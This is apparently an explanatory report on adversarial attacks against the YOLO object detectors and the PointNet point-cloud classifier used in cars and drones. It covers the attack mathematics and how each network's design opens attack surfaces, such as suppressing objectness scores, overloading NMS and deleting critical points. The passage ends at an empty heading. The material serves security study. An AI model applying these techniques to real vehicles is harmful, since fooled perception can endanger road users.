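# YOLO and PointNet as targets of adversarial attacks in vehicles and drones

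## Background: cameras, laser scanners and adversarial examples

YOLO and PointNet are neural networks that recognise objects in sensor data. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of networks that find and label the objects in a camera image in one pass. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, presented a network that classifies an object from an unordered set of 3D points, such as those from a laser scanner. Self-driving cars and drones rely on such networks to perceive their surroundings. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, place detectors such as YOLO in the perception layer of these machines and note that perception output feeds planning and control software with little or no human oversight.

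A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which training fits to labelled examples. A trained network can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still give a wrong answer on an input that someone has altered to cause the error. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and feeding it to the network is an adversarial attack. The attacks in this report happen after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls them evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself.

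### Pixels and points

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. An image h pixels high and w pixels wide is therefore a list of 3hw numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rescale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1, a common convention in work on attacks. The camera's resolution fixes the length of the list. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, describe a research vehicle with six surround cameras of 7.1 megapixels. Each camera produces about 21 million numbers per frame, whether the street is full or empty. Neighbouring pixels show neighbouring directions of view, so a pixel's position in the grid also carries information.

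A LiDAR sensor measures distance by sending out infrared laser pulses at many angles and timing their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface about 30 metres away, since the pulse travels there and back. The sensor uses the distance and angle to compute a point with coordinates (x, y, z), often with the strength of the echo as a fourth number. The points from one scan form a point cloud. Some pulses never come back because a surface absorbs them, lets them through or is out of range. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, point out that the system treats a missing echo as the absence of an object.

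The number of points therefore changes from frame to frame. Schwarzkopf and colleagues compared nine driving datasets and report an average of 175,500 points per frame for the Waymo Open Dataset, with a maximum of 215,900. Their own vehicle, which merges the output of seven scanners, averages 906,400 points per frame and peaks above 1.2 million. Most points lie close to the sensor. For a single 128-beam scanner in city streets, *LiDAR, GNSS and IMU Sensor Fine Alignment through Dynamic Time Warping* (2025) reports 260,000 to 280,000 points per frame, three quarters of them within 22.4 metres.

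Any one object gets only a small share of the points in a laser scan, and the number depends heavily on the scanner. In *Bench-RNR* (2025), a dataset of cars driving and parking in view of LiDAR units mounted on infrastructure, the number of points on the target car peaked at around 1,100 per frame with a 128-line scanner and 800 with a 64-line one. With a scanner that does not repeat its scanning pattern, the peak was about 150. A network may have to tell a car from a bush using only that many points.

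A point cloud also has no order. A file has to list the points in some sequence, but shuffling the list doesn't change the scene it describes, whereas shuffling an image's pixels turns it into noise. Qi and colleagues state that a network must therefore give the same answer for all N! possible orderings of N points, which is six orderings for three points and more than three and a half million for ten.

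Whether a laser scan is treated as a grid or a set of points is partly a matter of choice. A spinning scanner fires its beams in a regular pattern, so software can also store a scan as an image whose pixels hold distances. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded the driving dataset *nuScenes* with a 32-beam scanner, and *CrossLiDAR* (2026), a method for generating artificial scans, lists that scanner's resolution as 32 by 1,080. Other systems sort the points into small cubes, called voxels, before passing them to a network. PointNet works on the raw set. An attacker can move or remove points in a point cloud, or add new ones anywhere in space, but can only change the values of existing cells in an image.

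### One label or many boxes

Classification means giving one label to one object. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the largest number becomes the label. PointNet's classification network works this way, but something else must isolate the object first. Qi and colleagues specify that the input is either points sampled from a single shape or points that an earlier step has cut out of a larger scene.

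A detector takes in the whole scene and outputs a list of objects whose length is not known in advance. Each entry has a label, a confidence score and a bounding box, which is the rectangle or 3D box drawn around the object. A rectangle in an image takes four numbers, for instance two for the centre, one for the width and one for the height. A 3D box on a road usually takes seven, with three for the centre, three for the size and one for the heading. Street scenes contain many objects. According to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021), the driving dataset nuScenes has about 1.4 million labelled 3D boxes in 40,000 frames, or about 35 per frame, in 23 classes.

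Evaluating a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels, the combined area is 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67. If the error grows to 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33, even though the predicted box still covers half the car. For 3D boxes, the same formula uses volumes instead of areas.

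Evaluators then choose an IoU threshold, often 0.5, and count a predicted box as correct if its label is right and its IoU with a true box exceeds that threshold. They track precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects the detector has found) as they accept boxes with lower confidence. Average precision summarizes the resulting precision-recall curve in one number for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes. Benchmarks differ in their rules, and Caesar and colleagues defined their own 3D detection metrics, so mAP scores from different datasets are not comparable. Because mAP averages over thousands of objects, an attack that hides a single pedestrian in a single frame barely changes it. For such an attack, the success rate (the share of attempts or frames in which the intended error occurs) is more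 informative.

### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who also wrote the search for one as a problem in optimisation. Let x be an image with m numbers, f the classifier, and l a wrong label that the attacker would like to see. The task is to find a change r that solves:

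minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

In words, the attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the network output l while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. This is a targeted attack, because the attacker chooses which wrong label the network outputs. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do.

The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward to work with, since a label jumps from one value to another without warning. Attack methods therefore use a loss, a number that changes smoothly and measures how badly the network's scores fit a given label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turn the problem round with its help. They fix in advance a set S of permitted changes and look for the most damaging one:

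maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here L is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label and δ is the change. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that fools the network, while this version looks for the change that most increases the loss within a given size limit.

Both versions need a measure of the change's size, and Carlini and Wagner describe the three in common use. L₀ counts how many pixels differ. L₂ is the Euclidean distance between the two images. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. They concede that none of these perfectly measures what a person would notice. The three measures also suit some attacks poorly. An adversarial patch is a bounded printed or digital pattern that an attacker has optimised to change a model's output when it comes into view. The patch may be clearly visible, because its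 area is limited but the attacker can choose any colours within it. Adding points to a point cloud changes its length, so the original cannot be subtracted from the altered version. Comparing them requires a distance between sets, such as the Hausdorff distance, which Qi and colleagues use in their analysis of PointNet. It is the greatest distance from any point in either cloud to its nearest neighbour in the other.

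Three methods for solving the problem recur throughout the literature, and all of them use gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for every pixel value, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains networks in the first place, computes it cheaply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step:

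x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Each pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 120 becomes either 112 or 128. Goodfellow and colleagues propose that such small shifts can matter because a network adds up the effects of many inputs at once.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

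xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted image whenever a step leaves the allowed set. One run could end at a poor local maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from many random points. Even over 100,000 restarts, the maxima they found were far apart but had almost the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist, but the conjecture explains why PGD became a standard test of robustness.

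The Carlini-Wagner attack goes back to looking for the smallest change. It minimises a sum of two terms:

D(x, x + δ) + c · g(x + δ)

D is one of the three distances above. The function g measures how far the attack still is from success. In the form Carlini and Wagner preferred, g is the gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the logit of the target class, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant c sets the balance between D and g. If c is too small, the search stays at the original image, and if it is too large, the search succeeds quickly but with a bigger change than necessary, so they look for the smallest c that works. They also round the result to whole pixel values, since a very small change can disappear when a computer saves the image.

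The same approach extends to detectors and point clouds with some extra work. In a point cloud, the gradient with respect to a point's coordinates gives the direction in which to move the point. For a detector, the loss has to cover many candidate boxes. Kim and Kaur give this as one reason LiDAR detectors are harder to attack than image classifiers, because the change has to mislead the detector about both label and location in each region where it might otherwise place a correct box.

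### What attackers know, touch and want

Computing a model's gradients requires its weights, and an attacker who has them can mount a white-box attack. Few real attackers would know so much about a vehicle's software, but Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason for studying white-box attacks anyway, which is that they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Vassilev and colleagues include adaptive attacks, whose designers also know the defence in place, in the same worst case.

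A black-box attacker does not have the model's weights. If the model answers queries, the attacker can try many inputs and use the confidence scores, or only the final labels, to work out which changes help. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means building an adversarial example on a substitute model whose weights are available and then using it against the victim. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that an example made for one network often fools another with a different number of layers or different training data. Transfer suits attacks on vehicles because the attacker does not need to query the car or drone.

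Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, call transfer attacks "grey-box", while Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for attacks with partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its weights. Under the simpler division into white-box and black-box attacks, any attack made without the victim's weights is black-box, including transfer attacks.

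Attacks differ in the attacker's access as well as knowledge. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the pixel values or coordinates directly, which on a real vehicle would require breaking into its data pipeline. In a physical attack, the attacker changes something outside the vehicle, for example by sticking a printed patch on a sign. Guesmi and colleagues consider physical attacks more realistic but harder to carry out, because the pattern has to work despite changes in distance, viewing angle and light, and despite the limits of the camera. An attacker can also interfere with the signal between the world and the sensor, as in laser spoofing, where extra light pulses create false points in the point cloud. Many published success rates come from digital tests, which show how fragile a network is, but success rates on a road may be far lower.

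Four aims cover most of the research on attacks against vehicles and drones. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected. An appearing attack makes a detector report an object that is not there. A mislabelling attack leaves the object detected but gives it the wrong class, so that a stop sign becomes a speed limit. An energy-latency attack delays the output, so that even correct boxes may arrive too late. At 50 km/h a car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a modest delay leaves it less distance to brake. Vassilev and colleagues would count the first three as violations of integrity, since the output is wrong, and their taxonomy puts energy-latency attacks under availability.

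YOLO detects the objects in an image, so an attacker can try to make it miss an object, invent one or mislabel one. PointNet as a classifier returns exactly one label for whatever group of points it receives, so an attack on it alone can only cause a wrong label. The object then vanishes only if the surrounding software acts on that label, for instance by discarding a pedestrian classified as a bush.

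## How YOLO finds objects in an image

Most detectors before YOLO were classifiers that ran many times per image. R-CNN, a leading method of the time, used a separate algorithm to propose about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, ran a network on each region and removed duplicate detections. This took more than 40 seconds per image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) replaced these stages with a single network that processes the pixels once and outputs every box and label together. Later versions have changed almost every detail but kept this principle. The output of the 2015 network is small enough to work through by hand.

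### The grid and its 98 boxes

The software first resizes the image to 448 × 448 pixels and feeds it to a convolutional network. The network slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The 2015 YOLO had 24 convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every value in the layer before, so any pixel could affect any box. Redmon and colleagues considered this an advantage because an object's surroundings help to identify it. It also means that an attacker's pattern can change how an object is detected without touching the object.

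The output describes a grid of S × S cells covering the image. With S = 7, each cell is 64 pixels wide and high. The cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it, even if the object extends over many other cells. Suppose a pedestrian is 90 pixels wide and 224 high, with a centre 200 pixels from the left edge and 300 from the top. Dividing the centre's coordinates by 64 gives 3.125 and 4.69, so the responsible cell is in the fourth column and the fifth row.

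Every cell predicts B boxes, and each box consists of five numbers. Two give the position of the centre within the cell (0.125 and 0.69 for this pedestrian), and two give the width and height as fractions of the whole image (0.20 and 0.50). The fifth is the confidence, which Redmon and colleagues define as:

Pr(Object) × IoU

Pr(Object) is the probability that the box contains an object. A new image has no labeled true box for computing the IoU, so the network must estimate the product of Pr(Object) and the IoU from the pixels. During training, the target for this product is zero for a cell without an object and the actual IoU for a cell with one.

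Each cell also predicts C class probabilities, written Pr(Class | Object) because they are conditional on the cell containing an object. Each cell has one set of these probabilities, however many boxes it predicts. The full output therefore has S × S × (5B + C) numbers. For PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes, Redmon and colleagues used S = 7 and B = 2, so the output has 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470 numbers, which describe 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 boxes.

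Multiplying a box's confidence by a class probability gives the score of that box for that class:

Pr(Class | Object) × Pr(Object) × IoU = Pr(Class) × IoU

If the confidence is 0.8 and the probability of "person" is 0.9, the score is their product, 0.72. The software keeps a box only if its score reaches a threshold. Ultralytics, the company behind several recent YOLO versions, sets the threshold at 0.25 in the online demo of its current model, so a box with a score of 0.72 would stay. A low enough value for either factor removes the box. If the class probability stays at 0.9, the software drops the pedestrian's box once the confidence falls below about 0.28.

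### The loss

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss with five terms. In the table, a hat marks the correct value, q is the confidence and p(c) is the probability of class c.

| Error in | Formula | Summed over |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 · [(x − x̂)² + (y − ŷ)²] | responsible boxes |
| Size | 5 · [(√w − √ŵ)² + (√h − √ĥ)²] | responsible boxes |
| Confidence, object present | (q − q̂)² | responsible boxes |
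| Confidence, no object | 0.5 · q² | all other boxes |
| Class | (p(c) − p̂(c))², added up over all classes | cells that contain an object's centre |

Each cell predicts two boxes, but training assigns the cell's object only to the box with the higher IoU. Over time the two boxes specialise, for example in different shapes or sizes.

The size term uses square roots because a given error matters more in a small box. If the network predicts a width of 0.6 where 0.5 is correct, the squared difference of the roots is about 0.005. The same error of 0.1 on an object 0.05 wide gives 0.027, nearly six times as much. Redmon and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem.

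The factors 5 and 0.5 correct an imbalance between boxes that are responsible for an object and boxes that are not. In an image with three objects, three boxes are responsible for an object and the other 95 should have a confidence of zero. Without the factors, the gradients from those 95 boxes could overwhelm the gradients from the other three, and training sometimes diverged early on.

The class term of the loss leaves out cells without an object, so the network isn't trained to output any particular class probabilities there. Only a low confidence keeps an empty cell from producing a detection. If an attacker can raise the confidence over an empty stretch of road, a box may appear there with whichever class has the highest probability in that cell.

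### Removing duplicates

A large object, or one near the border between cells, often gets good boxes from several cells at once. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the surplus. It is an ordinary algorithm with no weights to train. *A method for detecting dead fish on large water surfaces* (2024), which builds on a later YOLO version, describes its core as sorting, choosing and suppressing. In full, the procedure is:

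1. Discard every box whose score is below the confidence threshold.
2. Sort the remaining boxes by score.
3. Move the box with the highest score to the final list.
4. Delete every remaining box of the same class whose IoU with that box exceeds a second threshold, for instance 0.5.
5. Return to step 3 and repeat until no boxes remain.

Suppose a network draws three boxes for "car", each 100 pixels wide and 50 high, with scores of 0.72, 0.65 and 0.40. The second and third boxes lie 20 and 50 pixels to the right of the first, so their IoUs with it are 0.67 and 0.33, as in the earlier example. NMS keeps the first box, deletes the second and keeps the third as a separate car. The third box is correct if another car is parked half behind the first, and a false detection if not. NMS uses only the boxes' positions, sizes and scores, so it can't distinguish the two cases. An IoU threshold of 0.3 would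 remove the third box, but it would also remove boxes around real cars in a dense queue.

Steps 1 and 4 are all-or-nothing decisions that provide no useful gradient, so attacks usually target the scores that go into NMS. Energy-latency attacks exploit the fact that NMS takes longer when more boxes remain after step 1.

In the 2015 YOLO network, non-maximum suppression (NMS) added only 2 to 3 percentage points of mAP because the grid already spread the boxes out. NMS became more important as later versions predicted thousands of boxes.

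### Results and weaknesses in 2015

On a Titan X graphics card, YOLO processed 45 frames per second, fast enough to keep up with a video camera, and reached 63.4% mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007. Fast R-CNN, a quicker successor to R-CNN, was more accurate at 70.0% but processed only one frame every two seconds. The most accurate version of its successor, Faster R-CNN, reached 73.2% at 7 frames per second. A smaller network called Fast YOLO ran at 155 frames per second with 52.7% mAP.

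Redmon and colleagues reported several weaknesses in the design. Because each cell predicted only two boxes and one set of class probabilities, YOLO struggled with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. It also had trouble with objects of unusual proportions, and it predicted boxes from coarse features because the network had shrunk the image several times. Badly placed boxes accounted for more of its errors than all other causes combined.

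YOLO falsely detected objects in the background less often than Fast R-CNN. Of Fast R-CNN's top detections, 13.6% contained no object, almost three times YOLO's rate. YOLO also worked better than R-CNN on an unfamiliar style of image. Trained only on photographs, it reached an average precision of 53.3% for people in Picasso paintings, against 10.4% for R-CNN. Redmon and colleagues attributed this to objects having similar sizes and shapes in art and in photographs. However, the paintings were not designed to fool a detector, so the result is not evidence of robustness against attacks.

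### From anchor boxes to 8,400 candidates

Redmon and Farhadi (2016), in *YOLO9000*, the paper that introduced YOLOv2, removed the fully connected layers and added anchor boxes. An anchor box is a template with a fixed width and height, such as a tall, narrow one that suits pedestrians. The network no longer invents a box from nothing but adjusts a template:

centre x = σ(t₁) + c
width = p · exp(t₂)

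Here t₁ and t₂ are raw outputs of the network, c is the column of the cell and p is the width of the anchor. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the centre can't leave its cell. An output of t₂ = 0 leaves the anchor's width unchanged, and t₂ = 0.69 doubles it. The vertical position and height follow the same rules.

To choose the templates, Redmon and Farhadi grouped the boxes in the training data by shape, using 1 − IoU as the distance between two boxes. Five templates found this way matched real objects about as well as nine hand-picked ones. *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review of the YOLO family, adds that anchors helped training converge. When Redmon and Farhadi first tried anchors, mAP fell from 69.5% to 69.2%, but recall, the share of objects found, rose from 81% to 88% because the network had far more boxes to find them with.

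YOLOv2 shrinks the image by a factor of 32, so an input of 608 × 608 pixels yields a 19 × 19 grid. Each cell predicts five boxes, one per anchor, and each box has four numbers for its position and size, one objectness score and its own class probabilities. For COCO, a benchmark with 80 classes, that makes 5 × (4 + 1 + 80) = 425 numbers per cell, and the full 19 × 19 × 425 output describes 1,805 boxes. Objectness is what the original YOLO called confidence, an estimate of Pr(Object) × IoU. Because each box has its own objectness score, an attacker can try to hide an object by lowering that score without having to change the class.

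*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) added predictions at three scales, using a coarse grid for large objects and two finer grids for smaller ones. For an input of 416 × 416 pixels, the grids measure 13, 26 and 52 cells on each side. Each cell has three anchors, so the network predicts 3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647 boxes, the number in the subtitle of *YOLO: You only look 10647 times* (2022). On COCO, average precision for small objects rose from 5.0 for YOLOv2 to 18.3 for YOLOv3, although YOLOv3 also had a larger network. A hiding attack on YOLOv3 has to suppress the object's boxes on all three grids, because one surviving box is enough to detect the object.

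YOLOv3 also changed two kinds of score in ways that affect attacks. Objectness became a yes-or-no estimate, with a target of 1 for the anchor that best fits an object. If another anchor fits the object fairly well, with an IoU above 0.5, training ignores its error. YOLOv3 scores each class separately, whereas with softmax the score for "person" can only fall if another class's score rises. A box can therefore be both "woman" and "person", and every class score can fall at once.

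A detector's head is its last part, which turns features into boxes and scores. Newer YOLO heads use neither anchors nor objectness scores. YOLOv8, from 2023, predicts one box directly at each grid location, without a template. According to Ultralytics, YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26 output four box numbers and one score per class for each candidate box, or 84 numbers for COCO. The highest class score replaces the product of two numbers that the 2015 YOLO used to score a box. Because these models have no objectness score to lower, an attack has to target the class scores instead.

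The usual input size today is 640 × 640 pixels. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, give the spacing of the three grids as 8, 16 and 32 pixels, so the grids measure 80, 40 and 20 cells on each side. With one box per cell, the number of candidates is:

80² + 40² + 20² = 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400

A car that fills 160 × 80 pixels covers about 200 locations on the finest grid, 50 on the middle one and 12 on the coarsest. The candidate boxes from most of these locations get low scores, but several usually score high, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) then selects among them.

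An object less than 8 pixels wide may fall between the locations of even the finest grid and then contribute nothing to training. YOLO26 treats such an object as 16 pixels wide when selecting candidates for training, but still trains the box on the true size. In a test on YOLO11, this raised average precision for small objects from 29.0 to 29.6.

### One box per object

NMS takes time and needs a manually set threshold. *YOLOv10* (2024), from Tsinghua University, showed how a YOLO network can learn to avoid duplicates without it. The duplicates come from one-to-many assignment, a training method that matches several candidates to each object. This gives the network many positive examples, but also trains it to report the same object from neighbouring locations. One-to-one assignment counts only one candidate per object as correct and trains the network to give its neighbours low scores. The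 network then learns to suppress duplicates, but from far fewer positive examples.

YOLOv10 trains two heads on the same features, one with one-to-many assignment and the other with one-to-one assignment. The one-to-many head provides a richer training signal, but only the one-to-one head runs after training. Both heads rank candidates by the same measure of how well a prediction matches an object, which keeps them from training the shared features in conflicting ways.

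YOLO26, which Ultralytics released in January 2026, has the same two heads. During training, the one-to-many head learns from the ten best candidates for each object, while the one-to-one head learns from one candidate picked from a shortlist of seven. The one-to-one head outputs at most 300 detections, each with four corner coordinates, a confidence and a class. The software then drops detections with low confidence, without comparing boxes with each other.

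Jocher and colleagues criticise YOLOv10 for giving both heads equal weight throughout training, although only one is used after training. In YOLO26, the one-to-one head starts training with 20% of the weight and ends with 90%. In their test, this change raised mAP without NMS slightly, from 46.4 to 46.7.

Ultralytics publishes these results on COCO at 640 × 640 pixels. The T4 is a graphics card for data centres, and the CPU is an Intel Xeon server processor.

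| Model | Parameters (millions) | mAP with NMS | mAP without NMS | T4, without NMS (ms) | CPU, without NMS (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n | 2.4 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 1.7 | 38.9 |
| YOLO26s | 9.5 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 2.5 | 87.2 |
| YOLO26m | 20.4 | 53.1 | 52.5 | 4.7 | 220.0 |
| YOLO26l | 24.8 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 6.2 | 286.2 |
| YOLO26x | 55.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 | 11.8 | 525.8 |

These scores look lower than the 63.4% of 2015 because COCO has four times as many classes and a stricter metric, which averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. YOLOv3 scored 57.9 on COCO when an IoU of 0.5 was enough, but only 33.0 under the stricter metric. Redmon and Farhadi complained in 2018 that mAP depends only on how detections rank within each class, so a detector can add false boxes with low scores and still get a perfect result.

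The abstract of the YOLO26 paper reports 40.9 to 57.5 mAP at 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds. The accuracy figures come from the head that uses NMS, but Ultralytics measured the times on the head that doesn't. Without NMS, the accuracy is 40.1 to 56.9 mAP. Ultralytics' *YOLOv10 vs YOLO26* also uses YOLO26's scores with NMS, and compares them with YOLOv10's scores without it, which are 38.5 for the smallest model and 54.4 for the largest. When neither model uses NMS, YOLO26 leads by 1.6 points for the smallest model and 2.5 for the largest.

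Whether a copy of YOLO26 uses NMS depends on its software version, settings and target hardware. Ultralytics launched the model as a detector that needs no NMS, and Jocher and colleagues still called the one-to-one head the default in June 2026. In September, with software version 8.4.142, Ultralytics made the one-to-many head with NMS the default because it scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher in mAP. Users can still switch NMS off. According to the Ultralytics documentation, several export formats for small devices, including RKNN and Edge TPU, can't run the one-to-one head and use the one-to-many head instead, while the format for Axelera chips uses the one-to-one head by default. An attacker who wants to overload NMS on a drone would therefore need to know how the drone's copy of YOLO26 is set up.

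Ultralytics still supports YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 for legacy projects and recommends YOLO11 alongside YOLO26 for stable production work. YOLO27 was still unreleased at the end of November 2026, with no launch date or downloadable weights. *What Is YOLO27?* by Roboflow, which has a competing detector, reports preliminary scores of 42.3 to 60.4 mAP across four sizes. The two smaller sizes would use NMS by default. The two larger ones would replace the grid of candidates with a fixed set of queries. A transformer, the type of network used in large language models, would refine these queries into final boxes without NMS.

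## How PointNet classifies a set of points

An ordinary neural network treats a shuffled point cloud as a new input because its first layer multiplies each number by a weight that depends on the number's position in the list. Swapping two points therefore changes the result, even though the scene is the same. Qi and colleagues considered three ways to remove this dependence on order. Software could sort the points before passing them to the network. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, could train on many shuffled versions of each cloud until the order stopped mattering. Or the network could combine the points with a symmetric function, such as the sum or the maximum, which gives the same result for its inputs in any order.

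Sorting the points is unstable because small measurement errors can change their order. Suppose the software sorts by x coordinate, and two points at opposite ends of a bumper have x values of 2.00 and 2.01 metres. Two centimetres of sensor noise can make them swap places in the list, and the network then receives very different numbers in those two positions. Qi and colleagues argue that every sorting rule has this problem, because a perfectly stable one would have to arrange all of space along a line while keeping neighbouring points together.

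*PointNet: Deep Learning on Point Sets for 3D Classification and Segmentation* compared the options on ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 computer-made 3D models in 40 classes of man-made objects, with 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing. Each input was a cloud of 1,024 points sampled from a model's surface.

| How the network handles order | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Takes the points as an unsorted list | 24.2 |
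| Takes the points as a sorted list | 45.0 |
| Processes the points one by one (recurrent network) | 78.5 |
| Adds up point features, with a learned weight for each point | 83.0 |
| Averages point features | 83.8 |
| Keeps the maximum of each feature | 87.1 |

The last option is max pooling, which keeps, for each feature, only the largest value found among all points. PointNet is built around it.

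### From coordinates to class scores

The input is a table with one row per point and three columns for x, y and z, scaled so that the object fits into a sphere of radius 1. Turning a car doesn't change its class, so PointNet first tries to bring the point cloud into a standard pose. A small alignment network, the T-Net, computes a 3 × 3 matrix from the whole cloud, and PointNet multiplies every point by that matrix. The T-Net is a miniature PointNet with max pooling over 1,024 features. At the start of training, it outputs the identity matrix, which leaves the cloud unchanged. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* (Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran, 2026), the T-Net helps PointNet adapt to rotations and similar changes but doesn't guarantee the same answer for every pose.

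Next, a small network processes each point separately, using the same weights for all of them. The first layers turn the point's three coordinates into 64 numbers. A second T-Net then multiplies these by a 64 × 64 matrix, and three more layers turn the result into 64, then 128 and finally 1,024 numbers, which are the point's features. Up to this stage, the points influence one another only through the two T-Net matrices.

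The second matrix has 4,096 entries and is hard to train, so Qi and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, ‖I − AAᵀ‖². The penalty is zero when the matrix A is orthogonal, which means that A rotates or mirrors the features without losing information. Accuracy was 87.1% without any T-Net and 87.9% with only the first. With only the second, it was 86.9% without the penalty and 87.4% with it. Using both T-Nets raised accuracy to 89.2%.

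Max pooling then reduces the table of 1,024 features per point to a single vector of 1,024 numbers, whatever the number of points. Three ordinary layers turn this vector into 512 numbers, then 256, then one score per class. Leaving the T-Nets aside, the whole network is:

f(S) = γ(max h(x)), with the maximum over all points x in S

Here S is the point cloud, h is the small network that processes each point, and γ is the final classifier. The maximum applies to each feature separately. A second version of PointNet labels every point instead of the whole object. It attaches the pooled vector to each point's features, so the label can depend on both the point and the overall shape.

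### Critical points in a toy case

Suppose h produces only three features instead of 1,024, and a cloud has four points with these feature values:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| p2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| p3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| p4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The pooled vector u is (0.9, 0.8, 0.7). In this example, the classifier γ outputs "car" when the score u₁ + u₂ − 2u₃ is positive. The score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.3, so the output is "car".

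Points p1, p2 and p3 each supply one of the maxima, so they are critical points. Point p4 supplies none, so deleting it changes neither the pooled vector nor the answer. If p1 is deleted, the largest remaining value of feature 1 is 0.5, from p4. The score then falls to 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.1, and the network no longer classifies the set as a car. Copying a point any number of times has no effect. Qi and colleagues use this in a test on handwritten digits, where they pad small point sets with copies of one point. With average pooling, the copies would change the result.

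Theorem 1 in the PointNet paper shows that a network of the form γ(max h(x)), although it keeps only the maximum of each feature, can approximate any continuous function of a point set as closely as desired, provided that it has enough features. Continuous here means that the function's value changes little when the set changes little in Hausdorff distance. The proof divides space into small cells and uses one feature per cell to register whether the cell contains a point, so the pooled vector becomes a map of occupied cells. A cube with ten cells per side would need 1,000 features. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but does not show that training will find them. When Qi and colleagues plotted what a trained network had learned, they found features that respond to regions of many different shapes, spread across the whole space.

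Theorem 2 generalises the toy case. For every cloud S there are two sets, the critical points C and the upper-bound shape N, such that:

f(T) = f(S) whenever C ⊆ T ⊆ N

C also has at most K points, where K is the number of pooled features, because it is formed by choosing one point that reaches the maximum for each feature. N contains every position in space whose features all stay at or below the pooled maxima. In the toy case, a new point with features (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) lies in N and changes nothing. Any cloud T that contains C and stays within N has the same pooled vector as S and therefore gets the same scores. Qi and colleagues plotted both sets for several objects and found that the critical points (C) roughly trace an object's skeleton. The upper-bound shape (N) is the largest cloud that PointNet can't distinguish from the original.

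The guarantee is limited. With K = 1,024, the theorem allows up to 1,024 critical points, so every point could be critical in a cloud of that size or smaller, and a laser scan of a car often has fewer points. The theorem also does not cover what happens when a critical point moves or disappears, or when a new point lands outside the upper-bound shape. In the toy case, adding one point with features (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) lowers the score to 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.8 = −0.1. Qi and colleagues add that h is continuous, so a small movement of a point changes its features only slightly, but they do not specify how far a point can safely move.

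The theorem treats h as a fixed function of a single point. In the full network, the two T-Nets' matrices depend on the whole cloud, so deleting one point can change the features of all the others. The result still holds if T also includes the critical points of both T-Nets, but the limit then rises to 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 points.

### Accuracy, speed and random damage

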